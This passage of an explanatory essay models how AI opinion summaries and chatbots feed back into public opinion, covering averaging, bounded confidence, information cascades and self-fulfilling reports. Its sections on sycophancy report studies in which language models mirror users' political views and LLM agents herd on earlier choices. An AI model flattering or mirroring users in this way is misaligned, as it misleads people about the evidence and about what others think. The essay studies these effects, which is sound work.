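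Some philosophers think political questions have better and worse answers. Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that part of democracy's value comes from applying intelligence to what should be done, though he acknowledges that others doubt there are correct answers. But even if there is a right answer about the street, the plain average of people's moral views is the best estimate only if those views are unbiased, independent and equally reliable. Shopkeepers' views about a closure that threatens their income are probably biased.

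A third kind of question is how many residents support the closure, and the relevant mistake there is the prevalence error. If a digest mixes all three kinds in a sentence such as "readers think the closure would work", nobody can tell which standard to apply.

### What fresh evidence changes

The most important assumption is that each person gets only one signal. In *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011) analysed a model in which evidence keeps arriving. Each person assigns a probability to every answer on a finite list. In each round, they use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities on new private evidence, then average the result with their neighbours' beliefs from the previous round. Without new evidence, this is the DeGroot model.

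"Non-Bayesian Social Learning" proves that everyone eventually becomes certain of the truth under four conditions. Influence must be able to travel from any person to any other, and everyone must give some weight to their own evidence. At least one person must initially give the truth some probability. The group's combined evidence must be able to distinguish the truth from every alternative, even if no single person's evidence can.

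In this model, an aggregator that only averages beliefs is a member who never sees evidence. The theorem then implies that its training weights can change how quickly people reach the truth but can't prevent them from reaching it. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) extends the convergence result to people who combine opinions in different ways and change their methods over time. The paper also shows that communication can't make a group learn faster than its members' evidence allows, and that under some rules a single uninformed member can slow everyone's learning.

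Fresh evidence also weakens the case for slow refreshing. Suppose everyone in the town shares the same initial error, and each round they give 5% of their weight to new, unbiased evidence and otherwise follow the aggregator model. Without AI, the expected error halves about every 14 rounds. With a reliance of 0.2, it eventually halves every 19 rounds if ρ is 0.5 and every 45 rounds if ρ is 0.9, because the slower aggregator keeps repeating what people believed before the evidence arrived. A developer would want to refresh slowly when all the evidence on a question is already in, but quickly when a story is still developing.

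Evidence arrives only if people look for it, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that AI advice can reduce people's incentive to look.

If the truth keeps changing, as traffic does once a street has closed, new evidence isn't enough for a group to learn well. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, found that people also need access to sources with different kinds of information and an understanding of how those sources overlap. They illustrate this with many news outlets that combine their own evidence with a report from one common source. Suppose the truth is 40 and the common source reports 60. Half the outlets give that report 20% of the weight and average 44, while the other half give it 60% and average 52. A reader who knows these weights can tell that the source's error counts three times as much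 in the second group, and can recover the truth as (3 × 44 − 52)/2 = 40. A reader who takes the plain average gets 48. If a digest merges the outlets into one figure, even the reader who knows the weights is left with 48.

Real people often fail to allow for such overlaps. In an experiment in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), learning from others improved accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones. The gain was probably smaller in dense networks because they repeat the same information more often and people count it as new each time. An aggregator that everyone reads makes a network denser, so it may increase this double counting.

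### An aggregator with knowledge or errors of its own

Real AI systems also bring information from outside the group. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people's beliefs could become more accurate when a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, tailored to each person's preferred news sources and style, was added to their social networks. An aggregator with accurate outside information can bring a group closer to the truth than the average of its members' signals would, but the learning gap would count that improvement as a mistake.

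It can also add errors. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model an AI system that passes its errors to society and then retrains on what society believes. Their equations imply that small errors die out only if:

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)A + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

Each round, people detect and discard a share δ of the errors. They get a share μ of their information from AI, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before anyone sees them. Sharing and ranking amplify errors between people by a factor A. If people discard 10% of errors and get 20% of their information from unfiltered AI, errors die out only while A is below about 1.14. A perfect filter raises that limit to 1.39. If sharing and ranking don't amplify errors at all (A = 1), errors die out as long as people discard some of them each round.

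## When does the loop divide people instead?

An accurate digest united the town's two blocs because everyone read the same one and moved towards it. But people may ignore a summary too far from their own view, or move away from views they find extreme. Each person may also see a different summary, because AI systems adapt their answers to the person asking.

### Summaries that are out of reach

Bounded confidence, where people ignore positions beyond a set distance from their own, can keep the loop from starting. In the earlier example, the digest at 0.44 moved nobody when that limit was 0.2. When the limit was 0.3, only the larger bloc responded at first, so the blocs met at 0.51 instead of 0.44.

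Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated groups of 500 people whose opinions were initially spread evenly from 0 to 1. The Hegselmann-Krause model is the bounded-confidence formula given earlier, with threshold ε. Rodrigo added an AI "oracle" that had no evidence of its own and reported the group's average opinion. People gave the oracle a fixed weight between 1% and 32%.

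All opinions converged on about 0.5 when people listened to the oracle however far its opinion was from their own, even if they gave it a weight of only 1%. When people listened only if the oracle's opinion was within ε of their own, they usually stayed in separate clusters, much as they did without an oracle.

Some runs of the second kind did end in consensus. In those runs, people gave the oracle little weight and had a large ε. Rodrigo suggests that a weak pull leaves time for groups to absorb their neighbours. To see how this could work, suppose five people start at 0.28, 0.39, 0.5, 0.61 and 0.72, ignore anything more than 0.12 away, and see a digest at 0.5. If those within reach of the digest give it 10% of their weight, the people at 0.39 and 0.61 move inwards slowly enough to stay within reach of the outer two, and all five end up at 0.5. If they give it 70%, they move to about 0.47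 and 0.53 in the first round. The outer two have only reached 0.335 and 0.665 by then, so they are more than 0.12 from everyone else and stay there permanently.

The population also divided when some of the simulated people had evidence about a true value, which was 0.8. Without an oracle, the more weight these people gave to their evidence, the more the population divided, because they moved towards 0.8 too quickly for the others to follow. An oracle that everyone listened to could prevent this. Even if only 5% of people had evidence, everyone converged on 0.8 as long as they gave the oracle enough weight.

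A digest can also pull a group away from its nearest neighbours. Suppose 50% of a town is at 0, 20% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.75, and people again ignore anything more than 0.2 away. The digest reports the average, 0.325, which only the middle group is close enough to take into account. That group moves towards the average, which falls as the software recomputes it, until both settle at 0.28. The middle group's distance from the people at 0.75 grows from 0.25 to 0.47. The people at 0 are too far away to influence the middle group directly, but they influence it through the digest.

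### Summaries that hide how far apart people are

Araújo's model adds repulsion. Opinions run from −1 to 1. People move towards positions less than 0.6 from their own, ignore those between 0.6 and 0.9 away, and move away from any that are more distant. Both forces grow in proportion to distance, but repulsion is 0.4 times as strong as attraction.

Two equal camps start at −0.5 and 0.5. They are 1 apart, so they repel each other. For someone at 0.5, half of the population is in the opposite camp, so the outward push is ½ × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. A digest that gives the average, 0, is only 0.5 away and pulls them inwards with a force of 0.5. With a summary weight of λ, the camps therefore move together when:

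0.5λ > 0.2(1 − λ)

This is true when λ is more than 2/7 (about 0.29). In Araújo's simulations, the camps moved to the ends of the scale when λ was below this threshold and reached consensus when it was above it.

The threshold of 2/7 changes with the strength of repulsion and the number of camps. If repulsion is η times as strong as attraction, the threshold for two such camps is η/(1 + η), which is 0.09 when η is 0.1 and 0.5 when η is 1. With three camps, made up of 30% of people at −0.5, 30% at −0.3 and 40% at 0.5, the threshold is 0.18. The experiments on readers suggested a λ of roughly 0.05 to 0.5 for a whole audience, which is too wide a range to show which side of the threshold real audiences are on.

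The central digest works by hiding how far apart the camps are. The table applies Araújo's rule to three digests that all correctly give the average and the 50/50 split.

| Positions in the digest | Summary weight needed for the camps to start moving together |
|---|---|
| One position, at 0 | 0.29 |
| Two positions, at −0.15 and 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Two positions, at −0.5 and 0.5 | No weight is enough |

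In the second row, someone at 0.5 ignores the position at −0.15 because it is 0.65 away, so the digest has less pull. The third digest is completely accurate, and it drives the camps apart as fast as direct contact does. If people recoil from distant views, a platform would have to choose between describing a divided public accurately and bringing it together.

A summary weight that would have united the camps earlier can't do so once they have reached −0.7 and 0.7, because both then ignore a digest at 0 and nothing counteracts the repulsion between them. Once they are more than 0.9 from the digest, it repels them too.

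Errors in the reported shares have a different effect. To isolate it, Araújo set λ at the threshold, where push and pull balance and the gap between the camps stays constant. This time 55% of people started at 0.47 and 45% at −0.47, so the average was 0.047. The table shows the results after 20 units of model time, with the camps' positions calculated from the average and the gap.

| Digest | Implied size of the larger camp | Final average | Final positions of the camps |
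|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate shares | 55% | 0.047 | 0.47 and −0.47 |
| False balance | 52% | −0.114 | 0.31 and −0.63 |
| Majority amplification | 61% | 0.362 | 0.78 and −0.16 |

False balance moves the digest's average towards the minority, and both camps follow it. Majority amplification moves the average and both camps towards the majority. In the false-balance run, average opinion went from slightly in favour to slightly against, although the digest was off by only three points and neither camp crossed the middle of the scale. Govers and colleagues did not show that prose summaries move people towards the minority.

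These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Araújo did not fit the model to people or to any deployed AI system, and a unit of model time does not correspond to any number of days. When he added random changes of opinion to the majority-amplification case, the average still tended to rise, but individual runs varied widely. In all 128 runs, at least some people moved out of the digest's range of attraction.

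The repulsion is also an assumption, and the experiments on readers found little evidence for it. If η is zero, the two camps ignore each other, and a central digest with any weight above zero brings them together.

### Reporting the prevailing view

Feedback about the majority can preserve differences even if disagreement never pushes people further apart. The evidence comes from a model that is older than AI summaries. In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), Axelrod asked why differences persist if people become more alike when they interact. In his model, people live on a grid, and each person has a list of cultural features, such as language and religion, each with several possible traits. The chance that a person interacts with a neighbour equals the share of features on which they already agree. If they interact, the person copies one of the neighbour's traits. Neighbours with nothing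 in common never interact, so the grid can freeze into separate cultures.

Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro (2001), in *Effects of global information feedback on diversity*, fed the most common trait for each feature back to the population, much as a digest might give only the most popular answer to each question. In one version, the list of most common traits acted as an extra neighbour for everyone. In the other, real neighbours had influence only when their trait matched the most common one. The researchers concluded that mass media would tend to create differences in the long run instead of making everyone alike.

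They had tried only one number of traits and a few strengths of feedback. *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2007) covered a much wider range, using 2,500 people with five features each. With ten possible traits per feature, everyone ended up with the same culture if there was little or no feedback, but strong feedback left many cultures. With 30 traits, the population stayed divided without feedback, and weak feedback reduced the number of cultures. Feedback in only one interaction in 2,000 was enough, because it disturbed a grid that would otherwise have frozen.

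Strong feedback fails to unite people for a reason similar to bounded confidence. Someone who shares no trait with the message can't respond to it, however often they receive it. *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) calculates how many people this affects. With five features and five possible traits for each, the chance of having nothing in common with a given message is (1 − 1/5)⁵, or about 33%. If people interact only with the message, that third never changes. A neighbour who has already adopted part of the message can pass on a first trait that matches it, but stronger feedback means people interact with their neighbours less often.

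This finding would worry a developer who expected a popular digest to replace discussion, because in Axelrod's model the message spreads through discussion to people it can't reach directly.

However, the preserved diversity may be slight. Peres and Fontanari used a fixed message rather than one that followed the majority, and in every run the largest group consisted of people who had adopted the message in full. This group was bigger than all the others combined, which averaged about three people each on large grids. The researchers' fitted curve puts only about 0.2% of people outside the largest group when the message took up 5% of interactions. Counting cultures would therefore make the population look diverse even though nearly everyone agreed.

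The diversity in Axelrod's model may also be fragile. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* notes that in later studies it collapsed when people's traits occasionally changed at random, as real opinions surely do. Where the diversity survives, it is fragmentation rather than polarization, because the traits have no order and therefore no opposite ends. Starnini and colleagues similarly separate the mechanisms, listing bounded confidence under fragmentation and distancing under polarization.

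### Answers that agree with the reader

A comment digest shows everyone the same text, but a chatbot can give each person an answer closer to what that person already thinks. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A small change to the two-bloc calculation shows what it would do to the loop. Suppose that person i, with opinion xᵢ, sees this position instead of the average, s:

position shown to person i = s + m(xᵢ − s)

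The number m measures mirroring. At m = 0 everyone sees the shared digest, and at m = 1 everyone sees their own opinion repeated back. If people still move 10% of the way towards what they see, the gap between the blocs shrinks by 10% × (1 − m) per round. Half mirroring (m = ½) halves the speed of convergence, and full mirroring stops it. The gap grows only if m is greater than 1, which means people see answers more extreme than their own opinions.

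Chatbots have had this tendency for years. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) found that five early systems agreed with political statements about three times as often as they disagreed.

Newer tests measure how far models' answers shift when the prompt states the questioner's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 US survey questions on which the parties' supporters differ most. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. For a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%, a much smaller change. The change was smaller partly because the answers had less room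 to move left, and partly because the models seemed to treat the questioner as left-leaning by default. When asked what the person wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time even when the prompt gave no identity.

People rarely announce their party before asking a question. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their views through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages cover only answers that took a position.

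| System | Share of answers that took no position | Average answer to strong conservatives | Average answer to strong liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none | none |

Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. All six systems mirrored users' views on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that didn't mirror users on abortion were capable of doing so. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position for every user.

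GPT-5.5's answers to strong conservatives and strong liberals were 3.58 points apart. If those users are at 0 and 10 on this scale, that gap implies an m of about 0.36. This is a lot of mirroring, but far less than the loop would need to push people apart. A strong conservative still saw an answer nearly five points more liberal than their own view. DeepSeek's answers imply an m of about 0.81, although three quarters of its replies took no position.

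These values are unlikely to last. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one still accommodated conservatives on abortion but no longer accommodated liberals. The values also depend on what the system knows about the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues tested 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) and found that some responded more to a user's stated opinion and others more to a label for the user's political group. When a prompt contained both, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that in debates, a personalized answer was more open to the user's opinion than a generic one about 70% of the time. Adding neutral text instead of personal information made no difference.

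Some researchers dispute the label. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed their answers when assigned a political persona, but argues that this shows how easily a persona can steer a model, rather than a tendency to please the user. The objection is reasonable for tests that assign the model a persona, but less so for Timoneda's, which only gave the model information about the user. Either explanation has the same effect on the feedback loop, because readers respond to the text they see.

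A bigger limitation is that these tests measured the model's own answers, not how it summarizes other people's opinions. A chatbot could agree with a user about abortion and still report the national split correctly. It could also tell each user that most people agree with them, a prevalence error in a different direction for each camp.

### Does agreement push people apart?

The best evidence suggests that the loop usually doesn't divide people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

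The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected people to move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than no chatbot.

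Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount the flattery and keep the information. Participants with opposite leanings converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. Participants who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less often. In the formula, the ordinary chatbot's m was between 0 and 1.

Most of these decisions were less personal than a political identity. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots did not change attitudes to four highly polarized issues, but deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable ones sometimes did. Flattery seems to do more harm in personal disputes. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that sycophantic advice made people more convinced they were right and less likely to apologize.

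Moderate mirroring might even help a divided group. In the town, people who ignore positions more than 0.2 from their own never respond to a shared digest at 0.44. With an m of ½, the larger bloc sees 0.32 and the smaller sees 0.62, which are 0.12 and 0.18 from their own views. Both distances are under 0.2, so the blocs move toward each other and eventually meet at 0.44. In the culture model, González-Avella and colleagues similarly found that feedback about the most common traits among a person's immediate neighbours produced more uniformity than feedback about the whole population, partly because it left more room for neighbours to influence each other.

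This counts against a simple rule that every user should get the same answer. Cen, one of the researchers behind an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. Users would then share a starting point, and later answers could still be closer to each user's own views.

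Unequal mirroring slows the loop and also shifts the eventual consensus towards the side the system accommodates more, even if each answer seems moderate to the person who reads it. If only the town's larger bloc gets half-mirrored answers, it moves 5% of the way to the average each round while the smaller bloc moves 10%, and the two blocs meet at 0.35 instead of 0.44.

### Shared and independent errors

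Personalized answers also change the effect of random errors. Suppose 1,000 people read a digest that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with a typical error of 0.05. If they all read the same text, its error shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount, so the average moves but the differences between people stay the same. If each person gets a separate answer with its own independent error, individuals scatter a little, but the errors largely cancel in the average, where the typical error is 0.05/√1,000, or about 0.0016.

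Araújo simulated both arrangements with repeated summaries and a λ of 0.45. With a shared summary, random errors typically moved the final average by about 0.032, regardless of group size. With independent errors, the average moved by about 0.001 in a group of 960 people. Errors from a shared summary also persist, because the next summary reports opinions that the last error has already moved. The average therefore drifts further from its starting point the longer the loop runs.

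Independence is a strong assumption, because people who ask the same model separately may get similar mistakes. If σ is the typical error in one answer, N the number of people and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, then:

typical error in the average = σ√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is 0.32σ. The group's average still moves about a third as far as it would with a single shared digest, and adding more people barely reduces this.

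Different companies' models can also share errors. The Decoder reports that when the Washington Post put political questions to leading chatbots, most leaned left. Even Grok leaned left more often than not, despite its restrictive answers on abortion in Timoneda's test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both political perspectives in 93% of cases. Switching between chatbots that lean the same way would not cancel the lean.

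Mirroring is different again, because the error depends on the reader's opinion. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that all 21 models in one study adjusted their answers towards the user's political leaning. If a system mirrors both sides equally, the errors cancel in the overall average, but within each camp they all lean the same way. This keeps the camps apart for longer, however many people there are.

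Occasional large random errors can also divide people. Araújo placed two equal camps at −0.46 and 0.46, with λ at the 2/7 threshold and a shared central digest. An error of more than 0.14 puts the digest over 0.6 from one camp. That camp then ignores the digest but is still repelled by the other camp. With typical errors of 0.04, the gap between the camps had widened past a set limit by the end of the simulation in 15% of 2,000 runs. With typical errors of 0.05, it had done so in every run. When Araújo capped the errors at 0.14 but kept their variance the same, the gap never crossed the limit. Auditors who knew only a digest's typical error could not distinguish the capped errors from the uncapped ones.

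## Can an early majority become permanent?

In the averaging models, people respond to one another all at once, so speaking order doesn't matter. But comments arrive one at a time. If the first few visitors to a thread happen to agree, later visitors see a majority, and each may have a good reason to join it.

### How sensible people copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that an early majority can become permanent even if nobody cares about fitting in. Suppose residents post in turn, yes or no, on whether closing the high street would cut injuries. At first, both answers are equally likely to be right. Each resident has one private piece of evidence, such as a near miss they saw, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They can see earlier answers but not the evidence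 behind them.

The first resident follows their own evidence, so the second can work out what it was. The second gives the same answer if their own evidence agrees, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the two pieces cancel out. After two yeses, the third resident says yes even if their own evidence points to no, because the two earlier answers outweigh it. The fourth resident therefore learns nothing from the third answer and is in the same position. In the resulting information cascade, every later resident also says yes, whatever their own evidence.

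Now suppose the right answer is yes. The first two residents both say no if both have misleading evidence (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or if only the first does and the second's coin lands on no (0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.105). The total is 0.195. By the same reasoning, both say yes with probability 0.595. They disagree with probability 0.21, and then the process starts again with the next pair. This gives:

eventual chance of a wrong cascade = 0.195/(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

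However long the thread gets, its majority is right only about 75% of the time, barely better than a single resident. Three residents who pooled their evidence and followed the majority would be right 78% of the time, and eleven would be right 92% of the time. The thread does worse because, after the first few posts, people stop revealing what they know. Fewer than one thread in 2,000 gets past ten residents without a cascade.

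Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, also from 1992, reached the same conclusion for people choosing from a continuous range of options. Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute the mistakes in that model to its unusual payoffs, which reward only the exact right choice. They cite a result by Lee that people who can choose any point on a scale generally converge on the right one. Asking residents for an estimated percentage rather than a yes or no might therefore preserve more of their evidence.

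### From urns to songs

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each saw one ball, which pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time, and heard the earlier guesses. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. Only six students took part in each round, so the experiment could not show how long a cascade lasts.

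Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied musical taste in a much larger experiment, the Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They gave 14,341 people a list of 48 unknown songs to listen to and, if they wished, download. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

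Popular songs became more popular when people could see the download counts, and the same song's share of downloads varied more between separate groups of participants than chance would explain. The best songs, as judged by people who chose independently, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The popular songs' advantage and the variation between groups were both larger when the researchers listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them on a grid. A digest that opens with the most common view is more like the ordered list.

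In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking and showed people the false one, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

Even so, the early lead tended to weaken. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that some of the best songs in the reversed market eventually recovered. They also compared the two halves of the original experiment and found that downloads in the second half were closer to the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs appeared in a grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they appeared in an ordered list. People could listen before they downloaded, and their own judgment of the songs seems to have gradually outweighed the download counts,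 but few readers of a digest about traffic injuries can check the answer so easily.

Hashemi and colleagues then replaced the people with language models. Each agent ran on one of 13 models, picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Seeing earlier recommendations moved the agents' choices away from the ones they made independently, and on average this shift was about nine times as large as the human one when the order was random and four times as large with an ordered list. The agents did not consistently correct the shift over time.

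The comparison with humans is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music. The agents also herded less when they could consider 12 songs instead of four. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with an ordered list, so current models may herd even less. But the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves either.

In an earlier experiment, *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate a film in turn. Each agent first saw the average of all previous ratings, which is closer to an opinion summary. When the agents had different personas, a slight early lead for positive or negative ratings tended to grow. Without personas, the side that led at the start kept almost exactly the same share throughout. Each sequence began with ten random ratings, so that side could have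 led by chance. Every agent had to give a rating, so the results show copying rather than the silence in the paper's title.

### Reporting choices or reporting reasons

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a cascade can form without people seeing the whole history. In the yes-or-no thread, the difference between the number of yeses and noes is enough. An accurate tally therefore produces the same cascades as reading every answer. A percentage alone can be worse, because "60% say yes" describes both three residents out of five, a lead of one, and 60 out of 100, a lead of 20. A lead of one should leave a reader with contrary evidence undecided, whereas a lead of 20 should persuade them if the answers are independent.

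Reporting residents' reasons could keep new evidence available to others. Until a cascade began, a thread that showed residents each other's evidence as well as their answers would develop in the same way as one that showed only answers. After that, a resident who said yes despite having seen two near misses on the diversion route would still tell others about them, and enough such reports would eventually change people's answers. A digest could report reasons by saying that most residents expect fewer injuries but that six of the last eight described near misses on the diversion route.

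This works only if people write down what they know and the summary includes it. Reasons can also be second-hand, and double counting returns if three commenters repeat a statistic from the last digest. What people write may also be less credible than what they do. For example, a shopkeeper may post that the closure won't hurt trade while looking for premises elsewhere.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that people may also do better if the first group's choices stay hidden until everyone in that group has chosen. If a newspaper hid the first eleven answers and then published the tally, the majority would be right 92% of the time, even with no reasons reported, because people would have answered independently.

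*Steering the Herd* (2025) adds a planner, which could be a language model, to the cascade model. The planner influences how accurate each person's private evidence is, while people also learn from earlier choices. Public belief still stops changing once choices no longer depend on private evidence.

### Why a little news can end a cascade

A cascade of a million people contains hardly more evidence than its first two members supplied. After two people say yes, the odds that yes is right are 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1. If the next resident's own evidence points to no, the odds for them fall to 1.3 to 1, which still favors yes, so they say yes too. Since everyone after the first two says yes whatever their own evidence, their answers add no information, and the odds remain 3 to 1 however many people follow.

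Suppose the council then publishes a traffic count that favors no, and such counts are right only 60% of the time. The public odds in favor of yes fall to about 2 to 1. For a resident whose private evidence also favors no, the odds fall to 0.87 to 1, so that resident now says no. Answers depend on private evidence again, which ends the cascade, even though the traffic count was less reliable than one resident's evidence.

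Repeated releases of new public information make a lasting mistake much less likely. When private evidence is right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate an 81% chance that the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. An answer engine could provide such information by finding a new traffic study, but a digest that only restates the tally could not, because everyone has already taken it into account.

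News that arrives before the first post can help, but a weak public signal can also leave some people worse off, because it influences the first resident's answer and so makes that answer less informative to the second. An unreliable AI overview at the top of an empty thread could have the same effect.

Majorities that rest on a wish to conform or on fear of sanctions, by contrast, become harder to shift as they grow. The motive would determine how easily a later correction could undo the effect, but the results of Govers and colleagues' percentage experiment don't show which motive was at work.

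### Reports that make themselves true

A reaction function lets us model the feedback without choosing between these motives. It maps the level of support a summary reports to the level that appears in the next round. A report is self-consistent if these two levels are equal.

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether a published election forecast could ever be right, given that some voters might join the leading side and others might rally to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani asked a similar question about prices in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the reaction function, which maps reported support to resulting support, is continuous. On a square with reported support along the bottom and resulting support up the side, the function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal,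 where the two are equal.

Suppose support for the closure is 52% after a report of an even split, and each additional point of reported support raises actual support by half a point. A report of 52% would then bring support to 53%, so publishing the report would make it wrong. A report of 54% would be accurate after publication because it would bring support to 54%.

Continuity is a substantial assumption, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think real social reactions rarely satisfy it. Suppose 44% of residents always favour the closure, 36% always oppose it, and the other 20% back whichever side a report shows trailing, or split evenly if it shows a tie. No report can then match the support that follows it, because a report below 50% produces 64% support, one above 50% produces 44%, and one of exactly 50% produces 54%.

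The likely reaction depends on the setting. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on prediction markets, argues that forecasts are more likely to be self-fulfilling when no rival signal, such as a poll, dominates, and more likely to be self-defeating when the leading side stays home or the trailing side mobilizes. A small local issue with one digest and no polling fits the first case.

Self-consistency is also weak evidence that a forecast is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecast can agree statistically with the outcomes it causes and still have the largest error of any forecast available. Suppose every resident did whatever a report predicted. If the report gave each resident a 50% chance of supporting the closure, about half would support it, but the forecast wouldn't show which ones. If it gave each a 100% chance, they would all support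 it and the forecast would have no errors.

### Two outcomes from one population

The following is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. In each round, a share f of people follow the summary, dividing between the two sides in the proportions it implies. The rest divide evenly. The summary amplifies the majority by Araújo's formula, which multiplies the log-odds by a. With q again the real share in favour and q̂ the implied one:

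next share = (1 − f)/2 + f q̂

An even split reproduces itself, since q̂ is ½ when q is ½. We can test whether it is stable by giving one side a small lead d, so that q = ½ + d. The log-odds are then about 4d, and the summary turns them into 4ad, which corresponds to a share of ½ + ad. Only a fraction f of people follow the summary, so the next share is ½ + fad. Each round therefore multiplies the lead by f × a.

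If f × a is less than 1, the lead dies away. If it is greater than 1, the lead grows, but it can't grow forever, because the next share never exceeds (1 + f)/2. Above 50% the curve also gets steadily flatter, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once, and symmetry gives one more crossing below 50%. Both crossings are stable. When a is 2, they have a simple form:

stable shares = ½ ± ½√(2f − 1)

| Share who follow (f) | Factor (a) | f × a | Stable splits |
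|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 (accurate) | 0.9 | 50/50 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 50/50 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 72/28 or 28/72 |
| 75% | 2 | 1.5 | 85/15 or 15/85 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 79/21 or 21/79 |

In the third row, a thread that begins at 51% support reaches 56% after ten rounds and eventually settles at 72%, while one that begins at 49% settles at 28%. The summary also stays wrong, implying 87% support when the actual figure is 72%. The slanted averages in the two-bloc town, by contrast, became accurate once everyone agreed.

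People who ignore the summary can undo an early majority if enough of them lean the other way. With 60% of people following the summary and a factor of 2, a split of more than about 54 to 46 among the rest is enough, and the majority always ends up on the side they favor. With 75% following, the split would have to exceed about 74 to 26. An early majority is therefore most likely to last when nearly everyone follows the summary or when the rest are almost evenly split.

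The experiments on readers suggested that summaries account for 5% to 50% of opinion change across a whole audience. That share differs from f, because followers here take their entire position from the summary. If the two were the same, multiplying f by a factor of 2 would give at most 1, which is too small for two stable outcomes.

A digest that reports only the winning side is more dangerous because its factor is effectively infinite. Suppose 10% of people follow the digest and the rest favour the closure by 55 to 45. If an early digest reports that readers oppose the closure, support in the next round is 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, so the next digest reports opposition again. In this example, a tenth of the audience is enough to keep a false majority in place. The lock-in hypothesis, covered in a later section, predicts this kind of persistence for chatbots and their users.

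### People who stop posting

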